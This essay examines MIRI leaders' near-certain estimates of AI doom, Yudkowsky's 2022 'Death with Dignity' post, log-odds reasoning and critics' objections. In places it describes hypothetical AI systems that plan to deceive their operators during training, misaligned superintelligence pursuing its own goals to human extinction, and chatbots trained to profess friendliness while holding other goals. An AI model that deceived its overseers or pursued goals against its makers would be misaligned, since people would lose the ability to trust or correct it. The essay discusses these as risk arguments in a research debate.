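# Near-certain doom estimates, "Death with Dignity" and the engagement of machine learning researchers

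## What MIRI's leaders said about the chance of catastrophe

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studies the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Its two best-known figures are Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded it in 2000, and Nate Soares, its president. Both expect AI systems smarter than people to kill everyone unless governments stop companies from building them. Yudkowsky stated this view most famously in a post on the online forum LessWrong on 1 April 2022. He announced a new MIRI strategy, "Death with Dignity", and wrote that humanity was obviously not going to solve the problem.

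For years, MIRI mainly tried to reach machine learning researchers, meaning people who publish or do technical work on systems that learn from data. Observers disagree about how near-certain doom estimates affect these researchers. Some suspect that the estimates sound like an untestable creed. Others hear conviction in them, or worry that they keep talented people out of the field. No published study seems to have measured the effect directly. The usual summary of MIRI's position, that the chance of doom is above 90 percent, combines the views of people who disagreed with one another and answers to different questions.

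### Alignment, p(doom) and fatalism

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers intend. MIRI's leaders worry about superintelligence, their term for AI systems that outperform humans at nearly everything. They think a misaligned superintelligence would pursue its own goals and that people would not survive.

The slang term p(doom) means a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or some similarly permanent loss of humanity's future. Its exact meaning varies between speakers. King (2024) points out in *Stop talking about p(doom)* that one speaker may mean death within five to ten years and another death within 80 to 200. He adds in a footnote that the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means death from AI at any time in the future, and that some people also count nuclear war and climate change.

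Conditions matter even more than dates. Someone might be 99 percent sure that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, but also think there is an even chance that governments will prevent anyone from building one. Their overall p(doom) would be about 50 percent. They would sound certain of death if only the first number were quoted, and undecided if only the second were. Much of what Yudkowsky and Soares have said in public is conditional, like the first number.

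A high p(doom) is also different from fatalism, the belief that nothing one does will change the outcome. A patient with a 5 percent chance of survival who takes a drug that raises it to 10 percent is pessimistic but not fatalistic. MIRI's position has always been pessimistic in this sense. The 2022 "Death with Dignity" post made it hard for many readers to tell whether it was ever fatalistic too.

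### The road to the 2022 post

MIRI's founders originally wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to alignment. For some years it mainly built communities of people interested in existential risk, and from 2013 it concentrated on the mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason.

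MIRI's pessimism predates the "Death with Dignity" post. In 2014, before Soares ran the organisation, the Financial Times reported his view as "only a 5 per cent chance" of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. That is the newspaper's paraphrase, and it concerns the success of safeguards, which on MIRI's view is close to the survival of humanity but not identical to it. After a conference in Puerto Rico, where the participants' cooperative spirit impressed him, Soares for a time put humanity's chances of success in double digits. He lowered his estimate again when the political situation worsened and when he decided that some of the key people were less on top of the problem than he had thought.

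In 2017 MIRI started a new line of research, most of it unpublished, to find foundations for AI that did not depend on gradient descent. Modern neural networks learn by this procedure, in which a computer adjusts the numbers inside the network step by step to reduce its errors. Soares hoped that a system built on other foundations would be easier to align. At the end of 2019 MIRI still reported steady progress. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy*, Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it at the centre of their work. He did not know whether to blame MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Part of the problem was that progress was too slow for a field he thought was working to a deadline. Some of the staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and some moved on to other experiments.

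After the failure, MIRI's leaders said they were still quite pessimistic about most alignment proposals they had seen. A sceptical machine learning researcher could fairly reply that the collapse of an attempt to avoid gradient descent is little evidence of what people working with gradient descent might achieve. MIRI's low opinion of mainstream approaches needed separate arguments, which its leaders had not yet set out in one place in 2020.

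### What the staff thought in 2021

The best evidence on opinion inside MIRI comes from a small survey. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked there, sent two questions to about 117 people who dealt with long-term risks from AI at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, two university centres and the funder Open Philanthropy, and 44 replied. Bensinger's *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021) gives both questions. The first question was how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity did too little technical safety research. The second was how likely the same loss was because of AI systems "not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

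Seventeen of the recipients worked at MIRI, and five respondents gave MIRI as their affiliation. Those five answered the second question with 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 percent, so only two were above 90 percent. As a group they were much more pessimistic than others in the safety field, with a median of 70 percent and a mean of 80, compared with a median of 30 and a mean of about 40 for all respondents.

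Five answers is a small sample, and Bensinger warned that it might be biased in either direction. Another 17 respondents named no affiliation, so they may include MIRI staff who can't be identified. The question's wording also makes the answers hard to interpret. One respondent objected that a future could be far better than the present and still fall drastically short of what was possible, which would count as a "yes" without anybody dying. Someone could therefore answer 70 percent but put the chance of extinction lower. Another respondent, who gave 98 and 96 percent, was clearly thinking of death, and explained that the people who deploy such a system would have expected "something other than instant death".

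In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10 percent to a claim close to his first question. In 2021, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations (58 percent) did so. He attributed part of the gap to changes in the field over those four years and conceded that the result cast some doubt on his prediction.

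### "Death with Dignity" and the April Fool's question

The phrase about dying with dignity first reached a wide readership in November 2021, when MIRI published a discussion between Yudkowsky and several other people. An anonymous participant asked how Yudkowsky would reassign the field's researchers if he could dictate their work. He replied that he didn't know. He saw no way out through hard work alone and hoped for a "miracle", meaning a surprise that proved his picture of the problem wrong in a helpful direction. He thought preparing for one probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", the mainline being the course of events he considered most likely.

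Five months later he devoted a post to the idea. He wrote that survival was out of reach, so people should aim to help humanity die with slightly more dignity. He measured dignity in log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of survival to the chance of failure. Doubling the odds always adds one bit on that scale, but the gain can disappear when the odds are expressed as rounded percentages. Odds of 1 to 999 and 2 to 999 both round to 0%, which is why he remarked that doubling humanity's chances would take them "from 0% to 0%". He also wrote that he had fought hardest earlier, when survival still seemed to have a chance of about 50 percent.

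The post's date made it hard to know how much of it to believe. Near the end, an imaginary reader notices that it is 1 April and asks whether the post is a joke. Yudkowsky answers "Why, of course!", then suggests it might instead be a preview of what he might have to say later if matters became so desperate. When the reader presses him on which version to believe, he tells them to work out what is true. He had explained a little earlier that he wanted to leave an easy line of retreat for people who might take the news badly. As a result, readers who were willing to take the post seriously could not tell whether he was serious.

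Bensinger tried to clear this up in a comment under the post, which Yudkowsky and Soares read beforehand and endorsed. On his account only two things were jokes: the title and the answer about April Fool's Day. The title was funny because a high p(doom) is not a strategy, and neither is a way of thinking about one's motives. The rest was an honest statement of Yudkowsky's views, though not a strictly literal one, since "0%" was his colloquial way of putting a very low chance. Bensinger also denied that it was a preview of anything. He then went through what people might take the announcement to mean:

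- A plurality of MIRI's research leaders, weighted by their say in decisions, think humanity's chance of success is very low and will run the organisation accordingly. True, he wrote, though not wildly different from much of MIRI's past.
- Everyone on the research team puts the chance of success at something like 5 percent or less. False, on the strength of the 2021 survey.
- MIRI will require its researchers to think in terms of death with dignity. False. The organisation did not dictate anyone's p(doom) or anyone's sources of motivation, and researchers did not need Yudkowsky's or Soares's approval for the direction of their work.
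- MIRI has given up on reducing the risk. "False, obviously."
- MIRI has made pessimism part of its identity and will refuse to become more hopeful if things improve. Again false, and again obviously so in his opinion.

The two leaders approved the comment, so it is good evidence of what they meant, but it is much weaker evidence of what people understood. Most readers of a notorious post never reach a long comment beneath it. The person who replied to Bensinger said the confusion was unsurprising, since a colleague of Yudkowsky's could only give his best understanding of which parts were jokes.

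The same person also complained that Yudkowsky seemed to think nearly every approach to alignment would fail, including those unrelated to MIRI, but was telling people neither to quit nor to work for MIRI. Some people didn't know what they were supposed to do and felt "hung out to dry". Bensinger answered with a list of suggestions, several of which called for more machine learning. He named the opacity of current systems as the biggest obstacle and recommended finding ways to understand them better. He also wanted teams that were excellent at running experiments to be ready in case a promising idea turned up. He acknowledged that Yudkowsky might not share all his hopes for technical work. Researchers who read only the title would have missed these suggestions.

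The confusion continued into 2025, when a New York Times profile of Yudkowsky, which the Indian newspaper DT Next ran under the title *DoomsdAI*, said that "some interpreted" the post "as an April Fools joke" and that he was turning from alignment to helping people accept their fate. The second claim is a misreading. When the post's imaginary reader wonders whether dignity means accepting certain death and giving up a hopeless fight, Yudkowsky replies "Don't be ridiculous", because giving up would not improve the odds of survival. The mistake is easy to make because "death with dignity" usually refers to terminally ill patients choosing how to die, and Yudkowsky used the phrase for advice to keep working.

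### From technical audiences to the public

Two months after the post, Yudkowsky supplied the arguments that many readers had found missing from it. MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect disaster, including the claim that failing on the first really dangerous attempt is fatal. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do everything a human brain can.

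In March 2023, Yudkowsky made his case in TIME magazine. *The aliens have landed, and we created them* (2023), a column published in BusinessWorld, quotes the central passage, in which he calls the death of everyone on Earth "the obvious thing that would happen" if somebody builds a superhumanly intelligent AI "under anything remotely like the current circumstances". He did not give a percentage.

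Policymakers and ordinary readers took MIRI's argument more seriously than its leaders had expected. In January 2024 the organisation announced that it would now prioritise public communication and policy over research. Its newsletter that April explained that MIRI had grown more pessimistic that anyone would solve alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time (MIRI, 2024). Apart from doing its own research, MIRI had until then mainly addressed people who might do technical work. It now wanted to reach policymakers and the people who might influence them, including AI researchers and the general public.

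This was a fair test of Bensinger's claim that MIRI's pessimism was not fixed, and the claim mostly held up. MIRI's leaders still thought the situation was bleak, but slightly less so than the year before. They had lowered their estimate for one route to survival and raised it for another. They thought policy was very unlikely to succeed and everything else even less likely, a position that was pessimistic but not fatalistic. One staff member dissented on record, arguing that research was still MIRI's real strength and that it should hire more people for experimental work. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive since 2023, later appeared on the podcast Clearer Thinking, where one of the topics was whether resignation to catastrophe is itself part of the danger.

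In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for a general audience. The claim in the title is conditional, and the text limits it further to a superintelligence made with anything like current techniques and anything like the present understanding of AI. In *Why Building Superintelligence Means Human Extinction (with Nate Soares)* (2025), a Future of Life Institute podcast episode, Soares called for an international ban on research toward superintelligence. Jon Bateman, introducing him on a Carnegie Endowment podcast, said Soares predicts extinction unless countries quickly agree to a binding freeze on most advanced AI research.

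### Whose figure is above 90 percent?

The near-certain estimate is most clearly Yudkowsky's. The journalist who wrote the New York Times profile recalls that in conversation at their first meeting, Yudkowsky gave a 99.5 percent chance that AI would kill him. As reported, he set no time limit and no condition about what governments might do. But by 2025 he was telling the same journalist to "Stop making up these numbers".

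Yudkowsky set out his objections to p(doom) in August 2025 in a thread on X, which a LessWrong contributor reprinted as *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* (2025). He argued that a useful estimate has to depend on what people do. He also argued that two people with the same number may have entirely different ideas of how AI works, and that most people lack the training in forecasting that would give such a number meaning. He thought that in practice people traded their p(doom) like an astrological sign. He preferred to ask what minimum policy somebody thinks would prevent extinction.

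A reader called Orthonormal answered that the dignity post had started the fashion by talking of success in remote log odds. Yudkowsky replied that the post was about changes in log odds and "at no point tried to give an absolute number". Strictly speaking he was right, because one can state a change in log odds without stating the starting odds. But in the same post he had called survival unattainable and joked about going from 0 percent to 0 percent, so a reader could reasonably conclude that he put the chance of survival below 1 percent.

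There is less evidence of Soares's estimate. The 5 percent figure from 2014 implies a 95 percent chance that safeguards fail, but it is old, second-hand and conditional on somebody building advanced AI, and he later moved away from it and then back. Bensinger removed the names from the staff survey, so the two highest answers may or may not have come from Yudkowsky and Soares.

In October 2025 Soares gave a comparison instead of a percentage. According to RNZ's *Could AI end up killing us?* (2025), a New Zealand radio interview, he thinks it a good bet that a child born today is more likely to die from something AI does than to finish high school. If almost every child whom AI doesn't kill finishes school, this is true once the chance of death by AI within about 18 years reaches roughly one half, so someone with a p(doom) of 55 percent could make the same comparison as someone at 95 percent.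 The comparison also requires advanced AI to arrive fairly soon. Most of MIRI's researchers took part in an internal poll in the autumn of 2023, and their median forecast for AGI was nine years, although one of them expected it to take 52.

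## MIRI's case for stating near-certain doom plainly

Yudkowsky and Soares could have kept their estimates quiet or toned them down for a wary audience. Yudkowsky gave most of his reasons for not doing so in the "Death with Dignity" post, which is more closely argued than its title suggests, and Bensinger and Soares later added others. The case has two parts, which a reader can accept separately. One concerns how a pessimist should choose what to work on, and the other concerns what a pessimist should say in public.

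### From hopelessness to dignity

Yudkowsky began by imagining how a warning would fail. Somebody at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, notices a sign that a system in training may be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what to do. Nobody knows, because detecting a plot doesn't show how to build a system that won't plot. The evidence is uncertain and competitors are close behind, so the managers carry on. Even if DeepMind and its rival Anthropic held back, Yudkowsky expected Facebook's AI laboratory to destroy the world a year or so later. Survival would therefore require both a technical solution and restraint by every company able to build such a system, and he saw no prospect of either.

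People who believe doom is nearly certain may find it hard to keep working, but Yudkowsky spends much of "Death with Dignity" arguing against adopting a more hopeful belief to make it easier. He imagines a reader who proposes a clever scheme for saving the world. Experts say the scheme is almost certainly misguided, but the reader wants to act as if it will work, since everyone is dead anyway if it doesn't. This reasoning looks respectable, because if all the value lies in the worlds where the scheme succeeds, there seems to be no reason to plan for any others.

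Yudkowsky replies that people who reason this way rarely do it only once. They assume away each new unwelcome fact on the same grounds, and the improbabilities multiply. If a plan depends on three independent assumptions that are each 30 percent likely to be true, the chance that all three hold is less than 3 percent. He adds that first impressions are far too optimistic in a field where nobody can fully test a design before relying on it. He would give perhaps a 50 percent chance to a scheme that seemed sure to work even to him, and no chance to one that seemed 40 percent likely to work. He has no data for these discounts and bases them on an analogy with rocket prototypes and computer security, where untested designs usually fail. He also thinks desperate schemes tend to do harm, because their inventors answer every criticism by saying that humanity is doomed otherwise.

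His alternative is to keep the bleak estimate but change the goal to raising humanity's log odds of survival, which people can do even when survival is very unlikely. This also leaves humanity better placed for the "miracle" he had hoped for in 2021, since only people who already have the skills, the resources and a clear view of the situation can exploit such a surprise. He warns readers not to count on one. When engineers are badly wrong about a rocket, it usually explodes sooner than they expected rather than reaching its target on half the fuel.

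In the comments, Yudkowsky applied the rule by accepting unlikely plans as long as their failure would not harm other efforts. One reader wanted to consider last-ditch strategies, such as halting the world's supply of computer chips and setting computing power back a few years. Yudkowsky asked how likely this was to work, and whether the world would then survive, and the reader conceded that the odds were low. Yudkowsky answered that an unethical plan with almost no chance of success would only damage the people who were gathering resources and watching for a real opportunity. When the same reader asked about enhancing human intelligence, Yudkowsky doubted there was time but favoured starting anyway, as "a bit more dignified".

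### Surrender, panic and comforting lies

Yudkowsky rejects giving up and says that anyone who fights a little longer dies with a little more dignity. But he also says he was taking some time off and trying less hard than before, because he had somewhat burned himself out when the odds looked better.

Another imaginary reader asks whether to run through the streets wailing. Yudkowsky recommends breaking down in private or with a trusted friend instead. His practical reason is that public hysteria would make people associate the belief with those who can't control their emotions, which would weaken everyone's position if an unexpected hope appeared. So he did care how his opinion looked to outsiders, although many of his critics have assumed he didn't.

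Yudkowsky is firmest about lying. The imaginary reader suggests pretending there is more hope than there is, to keep the public calm and bring in money from supporters. Yudkowsky answers that if good people lie whenever it seems useful, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they lose the ability to coordinate with others or among themselves. The loss would matter most when an opportunity came, because somebody would then have to persuade the public to act on the truth after years of telling it something else.

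The post's summary calls survival "unattainable", which, read literally, is incompatible with the log-odds measure Yudkowsky proposes. A chance of zero has no logarithm, and doubling it leaves it at zero, so no project could earn any dignity. He grants further down that enough dignity could in principle mean nobody dies, though he immediately adds that real life doesn't go that way. People who read only the summary will infer that he thinks survival is impossible, whereas the full post suggests he thinks it very improbable.

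Even careful readers couldn't tell how improbable Yudkowsky thought success was. One, who writes as Raemon, had no idea whether he meant 0.1, 0.001 or 0.00000001. Bensinger told another reader that he would be astonished if Yudkowsky's estimate was as low as one in a billion. One in 100,000 was far below Bensinger's own estimate, but that gap didn't make him think there must be a misunderstanding. One in 100 and one in 100,000 both sound like certain death in conversation, but they are about ten doublings apart on Yudkowsky's scale.

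### What one bit is worth

Because one bit doubles the odds, p/(1 − p), it raises a chance of survival p to 2p/(1 + p), with these results:

| Chance before | Chance after one bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

One bit, which doubles the odds, adds about 17 times as many percentage points to a 50 percent chance as to a 1 percent chance. The gain is largest when the starting chance is about 41 percent, and it shrinks towards zero as the starting chance nears 0 or 100 percent. Getting from 1 percent to 50 percent takes about 6.6 bits, since the odds have to grow 99-fold, and getting there from 0.1 percent takes almost 10.

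The plain probability of survival matters to anyone deciding whether to work on alignment. Suppose two researchers agree that a project would add one bit to the log odds of survival. The one who puts survival at 50 percent expects the project to add almost 17 percentage points, and the one who puts it at 1 percent expects it to add about one. This difference doesn't show in log odds, which is why they are good for morale. The pessimist still has plenty of reason to act, since one percentage point for eight billion people is 80 million lives in expectation. But to compare alignment with another career, the pessimist needs the plain probability. Yudkowsky seems to agree, since he wrote that the times when the curve of probability against log odds is steep are relatively more important, and gave this as a reason for having worked hardest then.

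A commenter pointed out that maximising log odds can also lead to bad choices. Suppose one plan gives humanity a 0.5 percent chance of survival, and another is equally likely to make that chance 0.1 percent or 1 percent. The second plan gives a 0.55 percent chance overall, so anyone who wants humanity to survive should choose it. But its average log odds are equivalent to a chance of about 0.3 percent, so someone maximising that average would choose the first plan. They might even avoid learning how good humanity's chances are, because learning this would spread out the possibilities and lower the average.

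Yudkowsky replied that log odds were meant for the short run, and compared them to a gambler betting only a fraction of his money while he expects better opportunities later. In the long run, he said, people should optimize for the actual probability of survival, and dignity is a stand-in to pursue until the odds have improved. This is a sensible answer, and it makes the idea more modest, since dignity becomes a rule of thumb for people in a very bad position and survival is still what they should want.

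The scale does have one clear advantage, which is that people who disagree about how likely doom is may still agree on how much a piece of work helps. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, described this advantage. He disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its words, but he liked counting progress in log odds. He imagined a breakthrough on a central problem that might cut his own estimate of the risk from 20 percent to 10, and Yudkowsky's from 99 percent to 98. The first change halves the risk and the second barely reduces it, but in log odds both are gains of slightly more than one bit.

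### Kwa's threshold argument

Thomas Kwa, another commenter, offered a reason to think that research really might add a constant number of bits, however hard the problem is. Suppose alignment succeeds only if the quality of the research exceeds some threshold T. Nobody knows in advance how good the research will be, so its quality follows a probability distribution with mean m. Kwa assumed a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal one. If s is its spread, then

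chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^((T − m)/s)),

and the natural logarithm of the odds is simply (m − T)/s. Work that raises the mean by one unit therefore adds 1/s to the log odds wherever the threshold lies. An optimist who thinks T is close and a pessimist who thinks it is far away should give the same work the same number of points.

The result depends on the shape of the curve. With a normal distribution and a threshold three standard deviations above the mean, the first standard deviation of improvement adds about 4.1 bits, the second 3.0 and the third 2.4. The same progress therefore adds more bits when the odds of success are lower. A distribution with much heavier tails than the logistic reverses the pattern. Nobody knows which curve describes alignment research or can run the experiment repeatedly to find out.

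Other requirements for survival also limit how much research can help. In Yudkowsky's story, a solution at one laboratory doesn't help if a less careful one ignores it. If there is only a 10 percent chance that every laboratory would use a solution, even perfect research can't raise the chance of survival above 10 percent. While a solution is very unlikely, each improvement still adds a nearly constant number of bits, but the gains shrink toward zero as a solution becomes probable. Research that makes AI more powerful as well as safer may raise the threshold along with the mean. Research that narrows the range of outcomes without raising the mean lowers the chance of success when the mean is below the threshold.

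Kwa's argument also assumes a single line between success and failure. *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book, answers "No", although they think partial alignment is still likely to end in catastrophe. If they are wrong, and partially aligned systems would leave people alive but worse off, the log odds of crossing a single line don't measure everything that research achieves.

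### Why say it in public?

Researchers could do this arithmetic privately without announcing a p(doom), so the case for speaking out needs separate arguments. Bensinger made one while defending the post. He thought critics were demanding more justification for a high p(doom) than for a low one. He wrote that both are factual claims about the world and that an ideal reasoner would scrutinize them about equally. He worried that holding alarming opinions to a stricter standard would make the people who held them censor themselves.

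The person Bensinger was answering denied wanting such a rule. The complaint was that Yudkowsky had announced an extreme estimate without explaining his reasoning or what had changed his mind. This reply seems fair, and the arithmetic of log odds partly supports both sides. Starting from even odds, it takes 6.6 bits of evidence to reach a 99 percent chance of doom, and the same amount to reach 1 percent. A machine learning researcher who dismisses the danger as a 1 percent risk therefore has as much to justify as Yudkowsky does, and both have more to justify than a colleague who says 50 percent. Bensinger's principle rules out holding pessimists to a stricter standard than optimists, but it doesn't justify near-certainty on thin evidence.

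Yudkowsky argued for candour partly because the alternative had failed. He wrote that he had tried for a while not to panic people, and it hadn't particularly worked. In his view, there were no plans left for a panic to disrupt. He also thought that if humanity survived, it would be partly because people had talked openly about the danger. Bensinger guessed that this was one of the main reasons for the post, since Yudkowsky and Soares had come to think success was likelier if the field had more honest conversations. But Yudkowsky weakened this argument by predicting that nobody would listen in the end. Policymakers later took MIRI's warnings more seriously than its leaders expected, which suggests that he underrated his own case for speaking.

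Soares returned to the subject in 2025 in MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*. He argued that listeners pick up on shame, and will treat the risk of extinction as an embarrassing belief if the speaker does. Speakers who present it as an obvious and serious threat are, he said, more likely to get a serious hearing. He described a dinner at which other guests would tell an elected official only that AI might help Iranians to build a nuclear weapon. The official replied that a bigger worry was superintelligence wiping everyone out, possibly starting within three years.

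Soares's other evidence came from people who had read the forthcoming book. He thought he and Yudkowsky had approached seven national security professionals. Five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. This response is better than an author would normally expect, but it is weak evidence about machine learning researchers. Soares reports that most people who work in AI declined to comment. They might have declined because of disagreement, company rules or caution, and he had no way to tell which.

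Soares advised friends drafting SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety, to be much more explicit about extinction. The governor vetoed a weakened version in 2024. One of the drafters concluded that a milder bill might have passed. Soares concluded that politicians had mistaken the bill for ordinary industrial regulation because nobody had told them plainly what it was for, but he accepted that the outcome fitted both explanations.

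In the LessWrong discussion of *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, several readers accepted the advice about shame but not the message Soares attached to it. One didn't believe that everyone would die if anyone built superintelligence, and suggested saying with equal confidence that the risk is real and society should do more about it. Another thought the dinner story was evidence about which beliefs go over well, but not much evidence about how to express them. Soares answered that people got lost in "turf wars" over whether the risk was 25 percent or above 90 percent, when both camps could say that the race to superintelligence was reckless. A reader with the lower estimate objected that the difference matters because, at 25 percent, a badly designed halt could leave the world worse off than no halt. That reader said they couldn't honestly call for a halt without giving details.

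Candour is a reason for people to report whatever p(doom) they have, whether that is 99 percent for Yudkowsky or 10 percent for a colleague. Soares distinguished between what people say and how they say it. By cowardice he meant hiding the content, and he acknowledged in a footnote that a speaker who seems arrogant or overconfident can annoy listeners and cause a backlash.

### Does unpopular conviction count as evidence?

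Sympathetic listeners sometimes take MIRI's bluntness as evidence of sincerity, because telling an entire profession that its work may kill everyone is unpleasant and risks ridicule and lost funding. Economists call a statement like this a costly signal. Such a signal is informative only if the burden is heavy enough to deter people who are faking but light enough that sincere people will still accept it.

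There is little evidence that MIRI lost much money by stating near-certain doom plainly. In May 2021, eleven months before the post, MIRI received about $15.6 million from a cryptocurrency investor and $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. According to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021), the larger gift was limited to $2.5 million a year until 2024, with the remaining $5.6 million available in 2025. Yudkowsky therefore published the post when MIRI had guaranteed income for years ahead. That income is also evidence against the cynical theory that he was frightening people to raise money, as is the fact that MIRI didn't run a fundraiser between 2019 and late 2025.

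The organisation did later see a financial risk. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) expected its $16 million in reserves to last just over two years, and didn't know how many of the donors who had funded its alignment research in 2019 would also fund communications and policy. This uncertainty came from the change in MIRI's work as much as from its pessimism. When MIRI (2025) finally asked the public for money, it set a target of $6 million and described its new purpose as raising an alarm about the race to superintelligence.

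MIRI's 2025 fundraiser fell well short of its target but was still the best in its history. *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports $1.8 million from about 350 donors, 195 of them new, and another $1.6 million in matching funds. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, and MIRI's reserves roughly tripled. Perhaps MIRI would have raised even more with a gentler message, but these accounts don't suggest that predicting near-certain doom was financially ruinous. They also can't show how much goodwill the message lost among machine learning researchers, who mostly weren't the donors.

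Yudkowsky has also put a little money on his view. In a bet described by the economist Bryan Caplan (2017), Caplan paid him $100 in advance, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. The optimist has to pay first because a pessimist who wins can't collect. In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan says that despite Yudkowsky's many followers, nobody else tried to make the same bet with Caplan until Greg Colburn took $250 against a repayment of $500. Such small sums are weak evidence of anyone's confidence, and the terms of Yudkowsky's bet amount to a 13-year loan at about 5.5 percent interest above inflation, which someone with high-interest debts might accept without fearing AI.

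The larger harm is probably the loss of reputation and allies. One commenter on the dignity post described a brother who refused to engage with AI risk because he saw Yudkowsky as an alarmist with a cultish air, though the brother's main examples were much older than the post. In a discussion of *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, a participant argued that Yudkowsky's total pessimism about technical approaches was hurting MIRI's campaign for a halt, because governments are more likely to agree to a treaty when technical experts support it. If this is right, MIRI has been losing the support it needs most. But this is one participant's judgement, made without a count of the experts lost.

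The most credible part of "Death with Dignity" may be its admission that MIRI hadn't solved alignment. A research charity that says its own research has failed gives donors a reason to leave, so it is unlikely to say so insincerely. The claim that everyone else's research will fail too does MIRI less harm. It may be true, but it could also comfort an organisation whose main project has collapsed.

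Even if Yudkowsky and Soares sacrificed a great deal by speaking out, outsiders could conclude only that they believe what they say. An overconfident person sacrifices as much by speaking out as a well-calibrated one, and may do so more readily. Members of doomsday sects have given up jobs and houses for prophecies that failed. Yudkowsky's two decades of work on alignment are good evidence that he is sincere. His sincerity is at most a reason for machine learning researchers to examine his arguments and predictions, which they have to do to find out whether he is right.

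### What the post told other researchers

Researchers who did make the effort in April 2022 found Yudkowsky's judgments of two researchers' work in the opening paragraph. He wrote that Christiano's "incredibly complicated schemes" had no chance of working before DeepMind destroyed the world. He also judged the work of Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who studies the inner workings of neural networks. At current rates of progress, he wrote, this work would at best let someone give "a highly speculative warning" that a system might be planning to deceive people.

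These were prominent figures. *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, an essay written for LessWrong's review of 2022, divides the alignment field into two camps represented by the two men, and places most safety researchers in industry in Christiano's. A machine learning researcher who wanted to contribute through ordinary experimental work would most naturally have joined that camp. The first substantial message of "Death with Dignity" was that the camp's leading members would fail.

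Yudkowsky had been somewhat more generous five months earlier. In the November 2021 discussion, he called Christiano's foundational ideas wrong, but said Christiano was one of the few people who had any, and that with ten more like him something might go right. He thought Olah was doing too little too late, but was exceptional in working on a path to anything important. He was harsher about nearly everyone else. He thought most of the field chose projects that were sure to succeed and produce a publishable paper, and that these projects would be useless against superintelligence.

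The April post also has a kinder passage, in which Yudkowsky asks readers to imagine a world without Olah, where probably nobody would even try to read an AI system's intentions from its internal numbers. He considers the actual world more dignified because somebody tried. This is real praise on the log-odds scale, but a researcher could easily miss it because it credits Olah with making humanity's death more dignified.

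Yudkowsky despaired because he believed humanity gets only one attempt at aligning superintelligence, not because he thought the people in the field were incapable. In the comments he discussed a world like the film *Groundhog Day*, in which a failed attempt simply restarts the clock. He was sure that he, Soares or Christiano could solve the problem under those conditions, and thought that possibly even Yann LeCun could. LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, is a prominent sceptic about AI risk, and Yudkowsky thought he would lose his optimism after about five loops. "It's not that hard", Yudkowsky wrote. He left this explanation in a reply far down the page, though it would have been useful for machine learning researchers to know, because it makes his pessimism a claim about the problem, which they could examine and dispute, rather than a judgement on their abilities.

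"Death with Dignity" gives little practical guidance. Readers can infer that better warning signs, a deeper understanding of current systems and an actual plan would all count as dignified, and Bensinger's suggestions in the comments pointed the same way. But when somebody asked Yudkowsky for advice on entering the field so late, he said he had none, because it wasn't clear to him what still made a difference. He also discouraged readers who were only partly persuaded. Near the end of the post, an imaginary reader asks whether to give his worldview a small probability of being correct. Yudkowsky would rather people didn't bother if they do so only out of obligation. Failing that, he wants them to conclude only that they should keep out of the way of "those gloomy people" and their hopeless plans. Many machine learning researchers who gave him perhaps a one in ten chance of being right could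 have recognised themselves in that reader.

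## The objection that near-certainty cannot be tested

Researchers who look for MIRI's predictions often complain that none can be checked before it is too late. The fullest version of this complaint is *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), an essay about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong, and scientists tend to distrust claims that are not falsifiable.

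The three founded Mechanize, an AI company, and they open the essay by saying that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. They therefore have a stake in the answer. Yudkowsky and Soares have staked their reputations on the opposite answer. Neither stake matters much, because readers can check the essay's argument for themselves.

### What Mechanize's founders object to

Yudkowsky and Soares expect anything like present training methods to give AI systems preferences very unlike people's. Barnett and colleagues point out that companies already use those methods, so the argument, if sound, should have consequences for existing systems. They concede that it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as proof, but they want some prediction about weaker systems that could turn out wrong, and they can't find one. A theory of deep learning (the training of large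 neural networks) that has consequences only for superintelligence is, in their words, "functionally unfalsifiable".

Barnett and colleagues object most strongly to how Yudkowsky and Soares treat good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares write that a chatbot's insistence that it is friendly is weak evidence about its motives, because its makers trained it until it said that sort of thing. They add that many different goals could lead a system to act nicely in some situations, and that most of those goals would have terrible results if pursued to the limit. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same of anybody. A coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office may be generous or may be trying to poison everyone, but the poisoning theory is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

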